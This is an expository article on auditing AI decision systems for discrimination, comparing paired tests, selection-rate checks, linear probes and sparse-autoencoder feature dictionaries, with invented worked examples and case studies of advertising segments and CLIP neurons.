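# Searching a model's internal features for kinds of discrimination nobody thought to test

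## Features, probes and the usual fairness audit

A fairness audit tests whether a decision system treats people differently because of an attribute such as sex, race or age. Economists developed the method to study human employers. Auditors now also apply it to AI models, because models do much of the sorting of job applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

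Nearly every such audit checks a list of attributes that somebody chose in advance. Bias and fairness metrics "always measure known attributes", as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues put it in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024). But a model could treat people differently along any number of lines, or discrimination axes, including some that no law mentions and no auditor has imagined. Auditors might lengthen the list by using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to look at what the model represents about people and see whether any of it deserves a test.

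### The black-box audit

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while in a white-box audit the auditor also reads or changes the model's internals.

The standard black-box method is the paired test, which compares decisions on two inputs that differ in one attribute only. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large one on fourteen large language models, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots. They took 6,006 real US job postings and built four pairs of candidate profiles for each, which makes 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. One had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each profile separately, and the race gap in percentage points was

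$$\Delta = 100 \times \left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\right]$$

The gap depends only on pairs in which the two profiles got different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named profile got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named profile did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black-named candidates.

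Because only the name varies within a pair, a gap like this is hard to attribute to anything else. The auditor still has to choose which groups to compare and how to signal them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymized résumés into twelve versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, by varying names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. That list is long for the field, but it has no Pacific Islander or nonbinary candidates. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group each version was meant to signal, the models recognized the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%.

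The choice of output also matters. All five models tested by Keita and colleagues estimated a higher average salary for the male version, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whereas Gao and colleagues found that most models released after 2023 favor women in callback decisions. The two designs also use different cues, so the output may not fully explain the difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants made nearly as much difference as the demographics did.

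Where records of real decisions exist, an auditor can compare selection rates instead. Under the four-fifths rule in US guidance, the auditor divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues applied the rule to about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had scored from applicants' play in online games. Across all applications, the rates were 52.5% for Black and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But 10.6% of individual positions with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants. Even this position-level analysis needed data on race, which only 40.2% of applicants had provided.

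### What a list leaves out

An invented example shows how both methods can miss an unlisted axis. A company's model screens 1,000 applicants, half of them women. A year spent caring for a sick parent appears on 100 of the résumés, and the model has learned to penalize that year heavily.

| Applicants | Number | Invited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a care year | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Women without one | 420 | 210 | 50% |
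| Men with a care year | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Men without one | 480 | 240 | 50% |

The auditor first runs a paired test on gender, submitting every résumé once as Anna and once as Adam. Both versions of a carer's résumé contain the care year, so both get the same answer. Anna and Adam each get 460 invitations, and the model passes. Next the auditor compares selection rates. The model invited 218 of the 500 women (43.6%) and 242 of the 500 men (48.4%). The ratio is 0.90 and the difference is not statistically significant, so the model passes again. Yet carers get invitations at a fifth of the rate of everybody else. Deleting the care year from the 100 carers' résumés would raise their invitations from 10 to about 50, but only an auditor who already had carers in mind would try it.

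Real hiring software has rejected people on odder criteria than this. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2020 survey of more than 8,000 workers and 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany. Of the employers, 88% agreed that their process screens out qualified high-skills candidates because they don't match the exact criteria in a job description. Fuller gave the *Wall Street Journal* two examples, which Peck (2021) repeats in *Recruiters stalk a certain kind of engineer*. Some systems passed over retail clerks who didn't mention floor-buffing experience, and others turned away nurses who didn't list "computer programming" on their résumés, even though the job only required data entry.

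Floor-buffing experience is not a protected ground, meaning an attribute on which a given law forbids discrimination in a given setting. Other hiring filters are more closely related to protected grounds. Fuller told Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* that about half of US employers automatically exclude anyone who has been out of work for more than six months. The reason for the gap may be an illness or a difficult pregnancy. The gap is then a proxy, a permitted piece of information that stands in for a sensitive attribute.

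Madsen and colleagues cite the floor-buffing and programming filters as biases so specific that only "qualitative explanations and investigations" could find them. These cases are a good argument against relying on lists, but a weaker one for looking inside models, because employers had specified the requirements themselves and Fuller's team learned about the screening from surveys and interviews. A better example is a résumé screener that a law firm's client was vetting in 2018. According to Communications of the ACM, its best predictors of success were the name Jared and having played lacrosse. The system had learned this rule from data without anyone writing it down.

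### Activations, neurons and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a single unit in one of the intermediate layers, and it contributes one number. One can also treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and talk about directions in that space. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognizable concept.

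The oldest way to look for a concept is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. To build one for religion, a researcher collects activations for a few thousand people whose religion is on record, fits a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the activations, converted into a probability) and checks its predictions on people whose data was not used to fit it. The procedure takes little compute and works well, but it requires labels, so the researcher has to name the attribute first.

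### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, does without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, their autoencoder computes

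$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

and training adjusts it to minimize, on average over many tokens,

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $F$ is the number of features. The strength of feature $i$ on this token is $f_i(x)$. The learned weights $w_i$ and offset $c_i$ determine when the feature switches on, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and $b$ is a constant offset.

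The first term of $L$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of each active feature and is weighted by $\lambda$. It includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because the network could otherwise avoid most of the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Since every active feature adds to the penalty, the autoencoder does best with features that each capture a recurring pattern. The hope is that these patterns are concepts, since a large body of text covers a great many concepts while any one passage contains only a few, and often they are. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an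 average token.

Nobody can read 34 million features by hand, so another language model writes the descriptions. The basic method, described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is to show that model some texts on which a feature fires strongly and some on which it does not, and ask what the first set has in common. A second pass checks and scores the description. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes one such check, in which a language model uses only the description to judge which of 100 texts will activate the feature, when half of them do. Describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50. At that price, a million features would cost somewhat over $90,000, mostly for scoring. The result is a feature inventory, a list of the features or neurons in a model with a description of each.

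Researchers now dispute whether an inventory needs a dictionary. They took up dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling text that fires a neuron from random text. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "religion" would pass for a neuron that fires only on Catholic parishes, and that difference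 matters to an auditor. Larger models also give an auditor more neurons to read for each decision. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured 23 open models and found that the larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### Encoded, used, expressed

Finding an applicant's religion in a loan model's activations could mean several things. Suppose a bank's model reads an application form and six months of account transactions. The form does not ask about religion, but some accounts show monthly donations to a mosque.

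*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) defines a model as *encoding* group membership if a classifier can recover it from the model's internal representation better than chance. This is a low bar, and a model that processes bank statements will probably meet it for religion.

A model *uses* religion if changing its internal representation of religion changes the decision. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding or removing a feature or direction while the model processes an input. If removing the religion direction turns some refusals into approvals, the model was using religion.

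Religion is *expressed* if outcomes for real applicants differ by religion, for instance if the bank refuses Muslim applicants more often than others.

A model can encode an attribute, use it or express it in its decisions without doing all three. The model may encode religion as a by-product of sorting transactions into categories and never use it for the decision. It may use religion but shift scores by too little to move any actual applicant across the cutoff, so the bank's records of decisions don't reveal it. Or the model may refuse people with short credit histories, and Muslim applicants at this bank may have shorter ones. Refusal rates then differ even though removing the religion direction changes nothing, because credit history is serving as a proxy. On the formal definition, however, an attribute cannot be expressed without being encoded. The model computes its decision from its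 activations, so if decisions differ by religion, the activations carry at least some trace of it.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing what a model encodes from what it uses. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) intervened on identity information at every layer of a language model, for six types of attribute. At one layer fixed in advance, the clearest causal effect came from the combination of race and political ideology, the type the model represented least faithfully. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered just six types and no effect survived the strictest correction in the search over all layers. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn against reading too much into the existence of a feature, since a model can have a feature for lying without lying.

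### Supplied and discovered attributes

An attribute is *supplied* if the researcher named it before looking, and *discovered* if the method found it. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction between tasks in which a concept is an input and tasks in which it is an output. A discovered concept can be familiar. The auditor in the hiring example knew what caring for a parent is, but didn't know to test for it.

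Whether an attribute is supplied or discovered depends on how the auditor uses the tool. A probe always works on a supplied attribute, but a dictionary can be used either way. If the auditor of the hiring model searches a feature inventory for "caregiver" and finds a match, the attribute is supplied, even though the dictionary was trained without labels. If the auditor instead ranks all features by how much they lower an applicant's score and finds one described as "time off work to care for a relative" near the top, the auditor has discovered the attribute.

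A dictionary offers little advantage when the auditor already knows which attribute to test. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. In one, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on a dictionary's features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. In the other, covering 500 concepts, simple methods such as logistic regression and prompting detected concepts better than the dictionary did. An auditor who already suspects religious discrimination should train a probe. The case for dictionaries in fairness work therefore rests on discovering attributes nobody thought to test. Peng and colleagues cite successes at discovery, such as finding which concepts in a news headline predict its readership.

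Discovery still depends on the auditor's choice of inputs. If none of the sample résumés contains a care year, the feature for it will probably never fire. Discovery also depends on the wording of the feature's description, which a language model writes. The model might have written "gaps in employment", which would lead the auditor to test something else.

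## The proposal to let a feature dictionary name what to test

Peng and colleagues apply their case for discovery to fairness auditing. They suggest using a feature dictionary to list the concepts in the inputs, then picking out those that correlate with the decisions, whatever they turn out to be. One research question they propose is which features high-stakes decision tools built on language models use. They ran no fairness experiment, so the proposal rests on an argument and on results from other kinds of data.

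In 2025 several groups reported that dictionaries perform worse than much simpler methods, while others were using dictionaries to find things they had not known to look for. Peng and colleagues think both sets of results are right, because all the failures involved concepts that researchers had specified in advance.

### The evidence against dictionaries

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the 113 classification tasks, one of which was to tell from a name whether an athlete plays basketball. They asked whether a researcher who already has five ordinary kinds of classifier gains anything from a sixth, built on dictionary features. For each task they kept whichever classifier did best on validation data. They kept the dictionary version in 14 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance on the test data. It didn't help when training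 data was scarce, lopsided or mislabeled either. Some features were also very narrow, such as one that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences but did not fire on the French translation.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. It scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above a text without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Dictionary features averaged 0.695. The best method, a simple one, averaged 0.942. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction. In steering, the dictionary scored 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking the model in a prompt scored 0.894. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later used labeled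 data to choose the features, which brought dictionary steering close to the performance of a light form of fine-tuning, but still short of prompting.

In March 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers announced that they would give dictionaries lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of that team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by tricks that were not in the detector's training data. An ordinary linear probe did this nearly perfectly. A probe on a single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data, and probes on about 20 features did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new tricks. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, which suggests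 that the dictionary loses some of the information about harmful intent.

*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result from fairness work. It examines automatic graders of second-language speaking tests for sensitivity to gender, age and first language. The feature dictionary weakened the signal that bias analysis depends on, most severely in the layers where bias had been clearest, so it did not improve on probing the activations directly.

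### How far the distinction answers it

All of these tests began with a named concept, and Peng and colleagues give reasons why dictionaries should do worse on them. A dictionary's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. And a model trained to follow instructions is easiest to steer by instructing it. Neither advantage helps an auditor who doesn't know which concept to probe or prompt for.

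But an ordinary probe can also help find a concept that nobody named in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset that mixed texts by people with texts by ChatGPT, and found that a feature that separated the two well fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. When they ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation and would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset. An auditor could do something similar by fitting a probe that predicts refusals and reading the texts on which it responds most strongly.

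Kantamneni and colleagues concede one theoretical advantage to the dictionary, which can separate many independent features, whereas a probe yields a single direction that blends everything relevant to the decision. This probably matters a lot when searching for discrimination. A lender's refusals will mostly depend on income and debt, so the texts that rank highest on a refusal probe will be about those, and a penalty that affects one letter in twenty will hardly show.

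Two of the negative results do apply to discovery. If a dictionary discards a concept, searching its features won't find that concept. Feature descriptions can also mislead. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from existing descriptions of dictionary features, so each concept came with a feature that supposedly detected it. These features produced the 0.695 average. When the researchers instead used labeled examples to choose the feature, the average rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often had a good feature for the concept under another description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the descriptions for signs of national origin would have missed it.

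Smith and colleagues at DeepMind ended up close to Peng and colleagues' position. They counted hypothesis generation and model auditing among the few promising uses of dictionaries, which had helped them notice formatting quirks in their own data. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move toward work it can validate on today's models. Nanda also coauthored *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which applies dictionaries to data analysis, including how different models' outputs differ.

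Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one can accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. That view is somewhat persuasive in fairness work, since anti-discrimination laws are largely lists of named grounds. The distinction explains why an auditor looking for an unlisted axis of discrimination needn't worry about a poor score at detecting basketball players. But it can't show that dictionaries are good at finding such an axis, because that requires comparing them with other discovery methods.

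### From a pile of decisions to a paired test

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, with a method called HypotheSAEs. Adding a paired test at the end turns their method into a fairness audit. Suppose a lender's model approves or refuses loans based on letters in which people explain why they want one. The auditor has 20,000 letters and doesn't suspect any particular kind of discrimination.

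1. **Collect decisions.** The auditor runs the model on every letter, records the answers and sets half of the letters aside.
2. **Compute features.** The auditor trains a dictionary on the other half and notes which of its thousand or so features fire on each letter.
3. **Select features that predict the decision.** A regression predicts approval from all the features at once, with a penalty that pushes most of their weights to exactly zero. The auditor tightens the penalty until 20 features remain.
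4. **Describe them.** A language model describes each of the 20 from the letters on which it fires. One description reads "mentions sending money to relatives abroad".
5. **Label the data afresh.** A language model reads the letters that the auditor set aside and marks which of them mention sending money abroad. It sees only the letters and the description. The auditor then compares approval rates using these new labels.
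6. **Run a paired test.** The auditor changes only this detail in each letter and submits both versions.

Most of the 20 features will be things a lender may well consider, such as a past default. Some will only correlate with low income. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses the second kind. Step 3 works with any statistical model, so the auditor can include income and debt as controls, and features that only stand in for them should drop out.

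Say the 10,000 letters set aside look like this:

| Letters | Number | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires, money abroad mentioned | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Feature fires, not mentioned | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Feature silent, money abroad mentioned | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Feature silent, not mentioned | 9,400 | 5,640 | 60% |

The feature misses 200 of the 500 letters that mention money abroad and fires on 100 letters that don't. The model approved 45% of the letters where the feature fires (180 of 400) and 59.6% of the others (5,720 of 9,600), a gap of 14.6 points. According to the fresh labels, it approved 40% of the letters that mention money abroad (200 of 500) and 60% of the rest (5,700 of 9,500), so the real gap is 20 points and the feature's errors made it look smaller.

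Relabeling works because the new labels don't depend on the feature. Peng and colleagues point out that the auditor no longer needs the activations once the concept has a name. A feature that misses two letters in five will keep missing them in detection or steering, but in discovery it only has to be good enough to lead the auditor to the right words. If it leads to the wrong words, the new labels will usually show no gap and the auditor drops the idea. If the description had read "names of researchers", the audit would have produced no false accusation, but it would also have missed the penalty on sending money abroad. The new labels can contain mistakes too, since a language model assigns them.

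Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a poor description can cost. Let $S$ be the size of the gap in approval rates, measured either by the feature or by the concept in its description. Let $p$ be the share of letters with the concept on which the feature fires, and $q$ the share of letters with the feature firing that contain the concept. Then

$$S_{\text{concept}} \ge S_{\text{feature}} - \delta \qquad \text{with} \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(p, q)}{\min(\Pr[\text{concept absent}],\ \Pr[\text{feature silent}])}$$

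In the loan letters $p$ is 0.60 and $q$ is 0.75, so $\delta$ is 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. The feature's gap is only 0.146, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It would do so only if $p$ and $q$ both exceeded about 0.86. The bound is a good reason to prefer accurate descriptions, but the auditor learns the actual gap from the fresh labels.

The 20 points are a correlation, since people who send money abroad may differ from other applicants in many ways. For the paired test, the auditor rewrites each of the 500 letters so that the same sum goes to relatives in the next town. The sum stays the same because a lender may reasonably consider money that can't go toward repayments. Suppose 66 letters are approved only in the new version and 6 only in the original. The approval rate is then 12 points higher for the new versions (60 letters out of 500). The other 8 points come from the cost of the payments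 or from something else about these applicants. But the 12 points depend on where the relatives live, so their location is a likely proxy for national origin.

An auditor who tests many descriptions will see some pass by luck, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs large-scale hypothesis generation with testing on the same scale.

### What the method has found

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other discovery methods on three real datasets. The first held pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random, with a record of which got more clicks. The second held restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third held speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, or 60 in all. On held-out data and after correction for multiple testing, 45 of the hypotheses from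 HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the other methods. The method with 20 asks a language model to propose hypotheses directly. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the runner-up took 15 hours and cost about $70.

Some of the results for headlines involve gender, a demographic attribute that nobody had supplied. Headlines about a woman and her personal journey got more clicks, and so did headlines with a male protagonist. The second-best method produced a vaguer version, "frames the content within a gender-specific context", which would leave an auditor unsure what to vary in a paired test.

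An auditor also wants to know how much a method overlooks. Movva and colleagues tested this by building datasets with planted answers. In one, the target was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics. HypotheSAEs recovered two of the topics exactly and described the other three slightly too narrowly or too broadly, for example naming New York state highways when the topic was roads across the Northeast. With fifteen planted topics, it fell well short of a complete list. Its labels matched the true ones with an average F1 score of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best rival method scored 0.40.

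The argument about unknown concepts required these comparisons, and their results favor dictionaries. However, the same five people wrote both papers, and no model made the decisions in any of the real datasets.

A follow-up, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), studied seven datasets in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers train chatbots on such choices, usually through a reward model that learns to predict them. The researchers trained a dictionary of only 32 features on the differences between the two answers. When predicting which answer people chose, the dictionary achieved roughly two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, with about four features active per pair.

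In data from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the other answer in such pairs often contained unsafe material. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gets 25%) and its other abilities did not suffer, so the feature had identified the examples that were lowering the safety score.

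Even a correct description of a feature is easy to misread. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. The result could be mistaken for hostility to environmentalism, though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The researchers caution that their features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them.

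### Embeddings or the model's own activations

Both studies trained their dictionaries on text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarize what a text is about. The procedure needs only the decisions of the model under audit, not access to its internals. This makes it a black-box audit, even though its main tool comes from interpretability, and an outsider could use it to audit a lender that never gives access to its model. It also takes little compute, because a dictionary for one kind of document can work with about a thousand features.

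The drawback is that such a dictionary lists the concepts that an unrelated model represents in the letters. The lender's model may react to something that the embedding leaves out. Movva, Milli and colleagues, for instance, removed math and coding questions partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. If a loan model penalizes phrasing typical of second-language writers, and the embedding doesn't capture that phrasing, step 2 cannot find it.

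An auditor who trained a dictionary on the lender's own model would be looking for what that model encodes. The auditor could then steer a feature to test whether the model uses it. The auditor could also find attributes that the model encodes but that have not yet affected any decision, which no method based on decisions alone can do. But such an audit needs access to the model's internals, and dictionaries lose information, as the speaking-test graders showed. Relabeling may also get harder. If a feature responds to faint cues about where a writer comes from, a labeler reading the letter may miss them.

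Researchers have tried parts of this proposal. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features inside a reward model and sorts them by whether they go with or against human preferences. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses sparse features as audit variables across a panel of models. It separately reports what the shared features don't cover, which would give an auditor some idea of how much the list leaves out.

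Image researchers began searching classifiers for unnamed biases before feature dictionaries became popular. An early method, TCAV, measured how much a classifier's predictions depended on a concept the researcher supplied, and a successor, ACE, removed the need to supply one. In 2021 Zhiheng Li and Chenliang Xu used an image generator to look for unnamed biases. They searched for a direction along which gradual changes to a picture swung the classifier's answer, and then a person looked at the pictures and named what was changing. By 2024 Younghyun Kim, Sangwoo Mo and colleagues could use software to name the biases. It captioned the images a classifier got wrong and extracted the keywords the captions shared.

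For text, a limited search found no study up to December 2026 that runs all six steps on a model making decisions about people. The closest is *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), which trains a dictionary on the activations of a classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. Its tool ranks 6,144 features by the classifier's predictions and errors on the articles that activate them. A user can find, for example, which features go with science stories that the classifier mistakes for business. The tool covers steps 1 to 3, but users have to describe the features themselves, and there is no relabeling or paired test. Five PhD students tried it for half an hour each and found the rankings helpful. But they saw only snippets of the articles, and for some features with high error rates they couldn't tell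 whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

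## Reading existing catalogs: advertising segments, image neurons and religion features

An auditor can skip much of this work if somebody has already published a list of the categories a system sorts people into. Advertising companies keep such lists, and interpretability researchers have made several for models. Readers have found entries for health, religion, pregnancy and home region. The advertising lists are a precedent only for searching this way. Companies wrote those labels themselves, so the labels are not evidence of what a model learns on its own.

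### Segments for sale

ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (2016) reports that Facebook placed its users in nearly 50,000 categories. Advertisers could use the "Ethnic Affinities" categories to hide an ad from people with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook assigned these affinities based on the pages and posts users had liked, without asking them about their race.

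The reporters then bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed at house hunters and hidden from anyone with one of these three affinities. Facebook approved it 15 minutes after they placed the order. They learned more from the purchase than from the list, because Facebook might have listed a category but blocked it for housing ads. The purchase did not measure who would have seen the ad.

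Facebook first responded by disabling the tool for ads offering housing, employment or credit, as Fortune (2016) reported that November. A year later ProPublica tried again and bought dozens of rental ads hidden from African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school kids and people interested in wheelchair ramps, among others. An interest in wheelchair ramps is a proxy for disability, but searching the menu for "disability" would not find it. Facebook then temporarily stopped all advertisers from excluding people by race (Inman, *Facebook says it's temporarily disabling all racially exclusionary ads*, 2017).

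The US government settled a housing case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, in June 2022. The terms, given in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, bar Meta from giving housing advertisers any targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected under the Fair Housing Act. Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time.

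The Justice Department also alleged that the algorithms Meta used to decide which users receive housing ads relied partly on protected characteristics. Nobody could have found that by reading the targeting options or fixed it by deleting some of them. Meta therefore had to build a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who receives housing ads. The Justice Department later announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026.

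A much longer list came to light in 2023. Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, found a spreadsheet on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analyzes its 650,000 rows, each of which names an audience segment and the company that supplied the data. There were 93 suppliers. Advertisers could pay to reach people through segments such as these:

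| Subject | Examples of segment names |
|---|---|
| Health | "Depression Medications", "ADHD recent adult diagnosis" |
| Pregnancy | "Heavy Purchaser - Pregnancy Test Kits", "Infertility / IVF" |
| Ethnicity | "Modest Jewish Enclaves", "Middle Class African Americans" |
| Religion | "Location Visited - Mosques", "Location Visited - Hindu Temples" |
| Money | "Tough Times", "Credit Crunched - City Families" |

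A few segment names contained instructions. The name of one list of adults to target for an ADHD drug ended in "NO COLORADO", and The Markup explains that some segments were off limits in states with privacy laws. Many of the categories would be hard to think of in advance. An auditor might have listed religion as an attribute to test, but probably not visits to a pregnancy-test shelf or the feeling of getting "a raw deal out of life".

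Even a list in plain English is easy to misread. Some rows are sets of keywords that keep an ad away from certain pages, such as articles about the coronavirus, rather than groups of people. The file dates from May 2021, so some of its segments may have been out of use by the time anyone read it. Christl (2023) points out in *The Xandr File* that it contains only descriptions of the segments, not the data. A label can also be wrong about the person it is applied to. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked a grocery chain for his data and found himself in "Tough Times", which a 2014 marketing document had described as older, lower-income singles in inner-city apartments. Bowers is married and called the income figures "way off".

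Microsoft removed the file after The Markup asked about it. According to Christl's page, German data protection authorities also opened reviews of Xandr and its customers in June 2023. A year later, the European nonprofit noyb filed a privacy complaint against Xandr, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Microsoft ad-tech subsidiary is breaking EU law*. A reader could conclude from the list that somebody offered to sell access to people under these labels. Finding out whether anyone used a given segment to exclude people from something would take a test like ProPublica's, or records of the ads.

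### Neurons in an image model

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) catalogs neurons in CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet. No company chose the catalog's entries. The researchers studied neurons near the end of CLIP's vision side and named each one only after looking at the pictures that made it fire most, artificial images optimized to make it fire, and the English words that made it fire when shown as pictures. In a sample of 50 neurons, they could interpret 76% as single concepts, and another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

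Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the neurons stood for regions of the world. These fired for a region's place names, architecture and clothing, and for faces of its most common ethnicity. Other neurons responded to the symbols, buildings and texts of particular religions. Another fired for words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly for sad or stressed faces, so the researchers called it a mental illness neuron. Others were closely linked to disability and pregnancy.

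One CLIP neuron represented being a parent, and responded to children, toys, children's drawings and words like "mom". Goh and colleagues took it as an example of a bias that nobody watches for, since CLIP might behave differently toward parents when a child's drawing is in the background. They presented this as a possibility and did not claim that CLIP behaved this way. The neuron is still the catalog's best case for reading a model's internals, because it gives auditors an attribute to test that few fairness audits include, and a cue they could add to or remove from a photograph.

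The researchers were more definite about the associations between concepts. One neuron fired for the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Afraid", and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the association extended beyond that neuron, they compared CLIP's activations for pictures of different words using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest they observed for any word without "terror" in it.

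OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a companion article, warns that such associations could denigrate certain people or groups. Its examples are a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Other companies' photo software had already tagged Black people as gorillas, so this last association was a known danger, but the researchers found it without testing for it.

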